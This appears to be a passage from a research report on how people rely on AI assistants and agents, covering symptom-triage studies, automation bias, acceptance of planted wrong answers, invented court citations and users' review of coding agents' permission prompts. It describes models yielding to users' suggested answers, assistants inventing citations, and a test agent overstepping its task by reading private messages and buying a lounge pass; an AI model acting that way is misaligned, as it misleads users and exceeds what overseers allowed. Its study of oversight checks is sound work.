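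A user's report of other people's opinions can have a similar effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, on written cases, some of which described family or friends playing down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that this significantly shifted the service's advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If the advice would otherwise change in 5% of cases, that odds ratio would raise the figure to 38%, but the interval allows anything from 16% to 66%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

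The same test produced the widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam. It required the service to answer with one of four letters and discouraged it from asking questions, which it would need to do when a message is incomplete. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in the exam format and as messages that a patient might write, and found that the measured failure rate depended on the format. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service fails in ordinary use. The effect of the relatives' opinions was measured in the same kind of test, so it also needs checking in free conversation.

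Outside medicine, Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that a user who suggested a wrong answer to a factual question could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%. Developers have since worked to reduce this tendency, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. Test designers can still use the method of asking the same question with and without the user's theory and comparing the answers.

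### Choosing from the model's suggestions

Participants in the Oxford study had to recognise a correct suggestion as well as receive one. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They had evidently dropped some of the model's suggestions with little idea of which were wrong.

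The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about 0.75 were correct (2.21 × 0.34). Someone who picked 1.33 of the 2.21 at random would keep about 0.45 correct conditions. Participants averaged between roughly 0.34 and 0.54, depending on the model, so many of them might as well have chosen at random. Part of the drop from 65.7% to under 34.5% therefore happened because people gave shorter lists than the models did, and each extra condition is another chance to be right. Asking participants to copy out all the model's suggestions would have raised their scores without improving their understanding.

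Users may misjudge an assistant's advice because they often ask about things they cannot judge themselves. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate three models' answers to questions written in the style of a patient. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were the ones that laypeople found harder to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to settle the matter, but if the pattern holds, making answers more thorough could also make them harder for users to understand, which could offset the gain in accuracy.

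In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the asking stage. They showed 600 laypeople in Germany a case written by a real patient and asked whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Participants answered again after seeing advice that the researchers had already obtained from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's advice and from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's.

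The participants could not have left anything out, so incomplete questions do not explain why ChatGPT's advice failed to help. The advice may have been less accurate than Ada's, or harder to turn into a decision. In interviews with 24 other people, some said that too much information had overwhelmed them, and that they saw a doctor when recommendations contradicted each other. The result for Ada is still evidence that software can improve laypeople's decisions, and that the Oxford result does not hold for all users and all software.

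Users also have to decide whether to believe what they have understood. Two Oxford participants explained their choices in terms people might use about a human adviser, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Other experiments measure how often people accept wrong answers, but the Oxford participants' opinions give some reason for concern. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although GPT-4o had not helped them.

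### Could cheaper tests have predicted the failures?

Developers would much rather run a benchmark than recruit 1,298 people, so Bean and colleagues checked whether a benchmark would have revealed the same problem. They tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for human candidates. But in several cases the benchmark score was above 80% while participants' success rate was below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

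The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap in level. MedQA had 40 relevant questions on pneumonia but only ten on brain haemorrhage and six on tinnitus, and a score based on six questions is mostly noise. With more questions, the benchmark might have predicted somewhat better which scenarios would cause trouble. But it still could not have shown that people omit symptoms, because every question contains the facts needed to answer it.

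The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated users. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it the scenario and let it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%, well above the human figures. Their choices were also far too uniform, with either all ten or none choosing the right service in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

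A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it identified the scenarios in which people do worst, but this one barely did. With GPT-4o, when simulated users were 10 percentage points better at choosing a service in one scenario than in another, people were about 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated users' results had no relationship to people's. Each comparison rests on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide. This simulated patient was a bad substitute for people, but the experiment used a single prompt and a model from 2024, and researchers have since tried to make simulated users more realistic.

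### Would the results be the same today?

The Oxford participants were imagining their symptoms, which could have raised or lowered the error rates. Real patients are frightened or in pain, which might make their messages shorter and more confused. They also have to find their own words for their symptoms, while the participants had a written description. But real patients have a stronger reason to keep asking, since the participants received £2.25 each whatever they answered. Real patients can also answer questions about their pain that a written scenario doesn't cover.

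The comparison with the control group also depends on local conditions. Many people in that group ended up on the NHS website, which is free, well edited and written for the public. In a country without such a site, people using the same assistants might have done better than the control group. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models alone chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, and laypeople alone 47.3% to 62.4%. These ranges overlap, so even a user who follows the model faithfully may gain little.

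The most obvious change is that current models know more and reason better than GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are more than two years old. Current models should therefore give wrong advice less often when a user's message is complete. Users might also leave out less information if newer models ask better questions, but greater knowledge alone would not reduce these omissions, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the facts.

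Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models and human participants. The closest candidate is a completed trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, which compares laypeople using a model from DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine. Until such results are available, a developer can use the Oxford rates as a starting point for estimating how many participants its own test would need. Any risk estimate for a new assistant that uses these rates should include a wide margin on both sides.

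### Publishing a private conversation by mistake

Users can also misunderstand the app's controls. In April 2025, Meta launched an app for its AI assistant with a public feed called Discover. Conversations were private unless the user pressed a share button and then confirmed the post on a preview screen. In June, TechCrunch and the BBC reported that the feed contained questions about medical complaints and legal trouble, some posted from accounts that could be traced to the user's real name. Many of these users seem not to have realised that strangers could read their posts.

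In Reason's terms, this was probably a mistake rather than a slip. Someone who believes that "share" saves a conversation, or sends it to a friend, presses the button on purpose and gets an unexpected result. A second button helps such a person only if it explains what will happen. Meta soon added a warning that posts were visible to everyone.

OpenAI had a similar problem that summer. People who created a link to a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box that made it discoverable, and thousands of these conversations turned up in Google searches, including some about mental health and other personal matters. OpenAI removed the option within days of the first reports. This was the stronger remedy by the FDA's order of preference, because it made the error impossible instead of adding another message for users to overlook.

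Neither case provides an error rate. Some people post personal conversations deliberately, and some of the posts on Meta's feed were jokes, so embarrassing posts can't all be counted as errors. The companies know how many people pressed the button, but they would have to ask a sample of those users what they thought it did. A usability test could have answered that question before release. With 15 participants, it would have had a 96% chance of exposing a misunderstanding shared by one user in five.

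## How often do users accept wrong answers?

Even users who describe a problem well and understand the reply have to decide whether to believe it. Researchers study this decision by planting wrong answers and counting how many people accept them. In one recent series of experiments, people who consulted an assistant accepted 58% to 80% of its planted errors. Older research on medical decision aids found much lower figures, from 6% to 11%, partly because the researchers counted different things.

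### Measures of reliance

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each one before and after seeing an assistant's advice. The advice is right 80 times, and the user's first answer is right 60 times.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answers that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

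Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. The common measures give very different results for this one user:

- Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all decisions = 86/100 = 86%
- Switch fraction = changed answers / all decisions = (24 + 6)/100 = 30%
- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice = 24/32 = 75%
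- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice = 6/12 = 50%
- Acceptance of wrong advice = final answers that match wrong advice / all decisions with wrong advice = (6 + 8)/(12 + 8) = 70%

The agreement rate and the switch fraction count good and bad reliance together. The 86 agreements include 14 errors, and the 30 switches include six changes for the worse. Both measures also depend on the assistant's accuracy. If its advice were right 95 times in 100 and the user behaved the same way, the agreement rate would rise to 89%, although the user would be no better at spotting errors.

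The rate at which users accept wrong advice can serve as a human error probability (HEP), because each wrong answer from the assistant is an opportunity for error. One minus relative self-reliance is the HEP for the narrower task of keeping a right answer. One minus relative AI reliance is the HEP for rejecting good advice, which matters when, for example, the advice is to call an ambulance.

Even when the acceptance rate is high, some of the errors may have happened without the assistant. This user received wrong advice on 20 decisions and got 14 of them wrong, but would have got eight wrong without the advice, so the advice caused only six of the errors. An analyst needs the total of 14 to estimate how often users end up wrong, and the six to estimate how much the assistant adds to the risk.

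Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires participants to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked for one. But someone who asks an assistant about a headache has often not settled on an answer. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, so these experiments could underestimate how often people accept an assistant's answers in ordinary use.

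### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. In the trial registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers call the errors subtle but clinically significant and say that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

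Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. After using a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores, the researchers report a gap of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjusted gap may be larger because the doctors with flawed recommendations would have scored slightly higher than the others given the same advice. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty, as the raw gap is also well inside the interval.

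Both figures understate the effect of a planted error, because they average over six cases and only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the loss in the flawed ones was about twice as large, at 23 points without adjustment or 28 with it. NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the scores of the rest, the loss among doctors who read the flawed advice was about 33 to 40 points.

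These figures measure points lost, and the acceptance rate could be higher or lower. The reviewers gave 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and a point or less for each smaller item, such as a finding that supported the diagnosis. An earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best diagnosis only two points, so a wrong diagnosis would have lowered the score by a much smaller share. Calculating a human error probability (HEP) would require knowing how many doctors read a planted diagnosis and then named it as their own.

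Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information has this effect whatever its source, so a mistaken note from a colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial cannot rule this out because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. A third group could settle the question if its doctors read the same flawed recommendations but believed that a colleague had written them. If scores fell equally in both cases, that would suggest a general tendency to accept advice, while a larger drop under ChatGPT's name would be evidence of automation bias. A fourth group without any advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

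*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a randomised experiment across 13 US states that included a baseline without advice. An accurate model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its conclusions, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. Flawed advice was therefore worse than none, but the experiment did not compare AI advice with human advice.

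The source of a wrong answer makes no difference when estimating how often doctors accept it, but it matters when estimating how much risk the assistant adds. If a colleague's errors mislead doctors just as easily as an assistant's, replacing the colleague with an equally accurate assistant creates no extra risk.

### Adding a warning to each answer

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to reduce the harm. In it, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every doctor, the recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged across three language models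 from different families.

The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be too small to matter much. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

The traffic light helps only if the other models detect the error. Planted errors are probably easier to detect, since there was no reason for the three models to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and a green light would then make the wrong answer more convincing. A developer would need to test such a rating on the assistant's own errors.

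### Lay users and "cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that directly measured how often members of the public accepted wrong answers. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

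Participants could choose whether to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. The following rates cover only the questions on which participants used the chat.

| Experiment | Condition | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
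| 1 | No time limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3 | No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3 | Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

These rates are HEPs as engineers use the term, but only for people who chose to ask. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions for which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of such questions overall (0.528 × 0.798).

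The assistant caused fewer errors than the acceptance rates suggest, because the planted answers were ones that people often give without help. A separate group without the assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.5% when a faulty assistant was available, a drop of 14.3 points. If the assistant affected only the people who consulted it, the drop among them was about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So in 100 consultations with a faulty assistant, participants accepted about 80 wrong answers, but would have answered only about 27 more questions correctly without it.

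Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. This makes users less likely to correct their mistakes later, since someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it.

Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They count everyone who consulted the assistant and followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, which could include people who worked through the explanation and found it convincing. Across the pooled experiments, participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its answer in 73.2% of cases, overrode it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer in 7.1%. A risk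 estimate should count these last cases as failures too, which raises the total failure rate to 80.3%.

### Do people stop using an assistant that makes mistakes?

Users who have seen an assistant fail could protect themselves by not using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

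The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants undervalued the tool when it was reliable, and between one error and five they lowered their bids by only 6 cents, when the change in reliability justified 20. Some of the caution was reasonable, because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it.

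The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore continue to use an assistant that fails on simple questions. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such errors make a tool look unpredictable.

None of these figures is a human error probability for accepting wrong answers, because participants decided whether to use the tool before seeing its output and never had to accept or reject a finished diagram.

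### Why were the older rates so much lower?

Stein reports that in older studies of medical decision aids, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The rate depends on which cases the researchers include. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* mentions a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions to follow wrong advice "in 6% of cases". If that means all cases, the denominator includes those in which the advice was right or the clinician was already wrong.

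In the numerical example, the user also gave up a right answer in 6 of 100 decisions, yet accepted 70% of the wrong advice. The same 6% rate could come from a user who gave in to wrong advice every time. This would happen if the advice were wrong in only ten of the 100 decisions and the user's first answer were right in six of those ten.

When medical researchers look only at cases with wrong advice, the rates are higher and vary widely. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, trainee doctors given wrong risk estimates changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the error in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly.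 A test that recorded only the category would have missed these failures.

Part of the gap in acceptance rates between doctors and Shaw and Nave's participants is probably real, because the doctors were working in their own field, while the participants were solving puzzles designed to make a wrong answer tempting. Shaw and Nave's rates are therefore a better guide to how often users accept errors that look right than to how often they accept errors in general. A developer who used 6% as the chance that a user accepts a wrong answer could still underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

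### Which conditions change the rate?

Performance shaping factors (PSFs) for accepting wrong answers should come from experiments that vary one condition and count how often users accept wrong answers, but few available experiments do both.

| Condition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Radiologists given wrong suggestions | 80% of readings wrong for inexperienced readers, 55% for very experienced ones |
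| Incentives and feedback | Shaw and Nave, experiment 3 | Acceptance of wrong answers falls from 80% to 58% |
| Time pressure | Shaw and Nave, experiment 2 | Little change in acceptance, but fewer correct answers |
| Past accuracy | Anthis and colleagues | Bids to use the tool fall from 27 to 21 cents |
| Task difficulty | Experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis | Harder tasks make reliance less appropriate |
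| Expressed confidence | Second trial by Qazi and colleagues | Accuracy ratings and a benchmark figure raise scores by 7.6 points |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

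*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment on brain scans. When the AI software marked aneurysms that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without it. With a general assistant, a user's expertise will vary with the question. A lawyer, for example, is a layperson when asking about a rash.

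Shaw and Nave's participants in the incentive group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. Because they received the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which made the difference. This matters because ordinary users may have strong reasons to be right but seldom find out immediately that they were wrong. Stein adds that in older experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automation, while having to follow procedures did not give the same protection.

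Turning such results into a multiplier requires assuming that it applies either to the probability of acceptance or to the odds. Acceptance fell from 80% to 57.7%, which is a factor of 0.72 in the probability but 0.34 in the odds. If an assistant's users normally accepted 20% of its errors, incentives and feedback would reduce that to 14% using the probability multiplier, or 8% using the odds multiplier. The experiment does not show which is right, because its participants all started from a high acceptance rate.

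With a limit of 30 seconds per question, participants followed wrong answers about as often as they did without one, but those who rejected them had less time to find the right answer. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, participants under time pressure overrode the assistant and answered correctly in 6.2% of consultations with wrong answers, down about 12 points from the rate without the limit. Estimates of how often users recover from wrong answers should therefore account for time pressure, even if it does not change how often users accept them.

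Task difficulty measurably affects how often users accept wrong answers, but there is no single rate that a risk assessment can reuse. Raees and Papangelis conclude that people without expertise rely more on AI advice as a task becomes more complex. Anthis and colleagues defined difficulty by which diagrams the tool had failed on, rather than by how hard it was for participants to judge an answer.

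The results on expressed confidence conflict. Raees and Papangelis list an experiment in which showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference to how appropriately people relied on it, whereas the ratings in the second Qazi trial helped. This may be because a warning helps only when it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. A developer would need to know what happens when an assistant phrases the same wrong answer more or less confidently, which neither result shows.

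The effect of past accuracy on acceptance could matter most as assistants improve. Stein warns that a review aid with 95% accuracy may do the most damage once users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Suppose an assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of errors that users accept rises from 40% to 80%. Accepted errors would fall from 4% of answers to 1.6%, so harm would fall by 60% even though errors fell by 80%. Shaw and Nave studied people in a single session, so their results do not show whether acceptance rises this way over months of use.

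Asking people whether they would check an answer is a poor substitute for watching them. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but who did so in the simulator.

### Invented citations and the missing denominator

Court records contain many confirmed examples of people accepting wrong answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about material made up by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the list contained about 712 decisions by the end of December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the list had grown to 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of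 them in the United States.

The list tripled in less than ten months. This may be because more lawyers were using assistants, or because judges and opposing lawyers started checking citations more often, rather than because lawyers became more careless. The large American share also depends on how many cases American courts handle and how many of their decisions are public, so it does not show that American lawyers check less than others.

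Calculating a human error probability (HEP) would require the number of times that someone received an invented citation and could have caught it. Charlotin says, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the list does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. The 2,184 cases would mean a failure rate of 11% if people had received invented citations in 20,000 drafts, but 0.1% if they had received them in 2 million. Both calculations assume that a court noticed and wrote about every failure.

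UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These rates help estimate how many wrong answers lawyers see, but not how many they accept.

Incident databases have the same limitation. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that incidents involving over-reliance increased as people used AI more widely, and remained a sustained share of all incidents. That share is a proportion of reported incidents, so it leaves out every use in which nothing went wrong.

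Researchers could estimate how common invented citations are in court filings by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. To measure how often lawyers accept invented citations, researchers would have to give lawyers drafts containing known fakes and count how many remain in the version the lawyers would file.

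## How well do users check what an agent is about to do?

An agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas an assistant's wrong advice does harm only when someone acts on it. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before certain actions. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked by default before running a command or changing a file. In the engineers' terms, this prompt is a chance of recovery, because the user can catch an error before the agent acts on it.

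Asking users to approve a command works only if they can tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run whatever code it contains.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Nearly every prompt is for a harmless command, so approving without reading almost always turns out fine, which reinforces the habit.

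Reading also takes time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 16 seconds per decision with a bare prompt, and 33 to 39 seconds with prompts that included the agent's earlier steps. At 100 prompts a day, a user would spend about 27 minutes on decisions with bare prompts, or about an hour if the prompts included earlier steps.

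Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Automatic approval also played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines. A risk estimate has to count these users separately because they never see the dangerous command. Some may still be checking in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from deployed agents suggesting that experienced users rely on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

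### What browser warnings showed

Web browsers had a similar problem with security warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 7% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23% in Chrome. For warnings that the browser could not verify a secure connection, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

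Only the malware figures approximate user error rates, because malware warnings were almost always right. Connection warnings often resulted from a badly configured website, so a user who continued may have made a sensible decision.

The clickthrough rates also depended on how often each browser repeated a warning. Firefox could remember an exception, while Chrome showed the warning at every visit. Suppose someone turns back at the warning for one site but continues to another site on nine visits. If Firefox remembers the exception, that person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Akhawe and Felt suspected that the extra warnings might also have made Chrome users less attentive.

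Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning, making the safe choice a bright blue button and putting the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that users heeded 62% of warnings after the redesign, up from 37%. In surveys, most people still did not understand the threat.

An agent's prompts can't simply copy this. Leaving a suspicious website is usually safe and only a minor inconvenience, but most of an agent's requests are legitimate, and a prompt that steered everyone towards refusal would stop the agent from working. A designer could steer users that strongly only for commands that another check had already flagged.

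### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on agent permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when a tester approved it.

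Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, so the human error probability (HEP) for this task was 86.4%. Sampling error alone would move that figure by about two percentage points either way. An automated check of the same commands blocked 937 of them (89.0%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the company assigned the timing at random, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The 5% is only slightly above the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary use, so late in a session the danger may have barely affected testers' decisions.

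The testers had little to lose because the code was not theirs, and research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. Claude Code users working on their own projects might therefore refuse more often than the testers did. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

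Anthropic was also justifying an upcoming change that would make the automated check the default for most individual subscribers. The company chose the commands, and different ones could have produced a rate far from 13.6%. That choice alone seems less likely to explain the 75-point gap between the testers and the check. Real errors may be less obvious than the planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had wanted, compared with 11% of the commands in the experiment. The company advised against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

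### Why a 97% approval rate is not an error rate

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they check, because most prompts should be approved. If 5 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%, which is more than real users do. A user who approved 970 and refused 30 could have caught all five dangerous commands or none. To calculate an HEP, a researcher has to know which commands were dangerous, which is why the experiment planted one.

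Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often, describe the work in ordinary language and concern something the user has an opinion about. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar emphasis in a survey of 203 developers. When asked why they step in, 65% chose that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% chose that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

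The 39% is also not a detection rate, because users may reject a safe plan in favor of a better approach or approve a plan whose danger lies in a detail. The figure does suggest that developers should put important decisions in the plan, where users are more likely to consider them.

### Does a person add anything to the automated check?

Readers can reconstruct the full table from Anthropic's published totals, together with the 800 commands that only the check blocked and the 6 that only a person refused.

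| | Check blocked | Check missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone missed 11.0% of the commands, and the person alone missed 86.4%. If either could have stopped a command, 110 (10.4%) would still have gone through, so adding the person to the check lowers the miss rate by about half a percentage point.

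The two also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Yang and Park's formula for dependence, introduced earlier with the THERP equations, puts a number on this. Here w is the 116 commands that the check missed, m is the 110 that the person missed as well, and k is the person's overall miss rate of 0.864:

a = (110 − 116 × 0.864) / (116 × 0.136) ≈ 0.6

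This estimate lies between THERP's high dependence (0.5) and complete dependence (1). But it is based on six refusals, and with sampling error alone the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The formula also requires the rate at which people would miss these commands if the two failures were independent. Nobody knows that rate, so the estimate uses the overall miss rate instead.

The dependence probably arose because some commands are hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, not because the testers trusted the check. In a product that includes the check, users who know about it may read even less, which would increase the dependence.

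In this experiment, dependence made little difference. An independent reviewer who missed 86.4% of dangerous commands would have left a combined miss rate of 9.5%. Dependence would matter much more with a careful reviewer. A reviewer who missed only 20% would bring the combined rate down to 2.2% if the failures were independent, but only to about 7.5% if a stayed at 0.6.

### Independent experiments

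Two smaller experiments with no company involvement found lower miss rates. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, using one of four kinds of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

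| Experiment and prompt | Participants | Unsafe share of requests | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | 1,053 | One per session | 86% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | Half | 55% | 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 20 | Half | 24% | 86% |
| Yan, plain description of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40% | 94% |

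People missed unsafe requests most often where those requests were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but someone who has just seen several suspicious requests has good reason to read the next one. Real agents seldom propose something dangerous, and their users may see hundreds of prompts, so the Anthropic experiment is more realistic in these respects.

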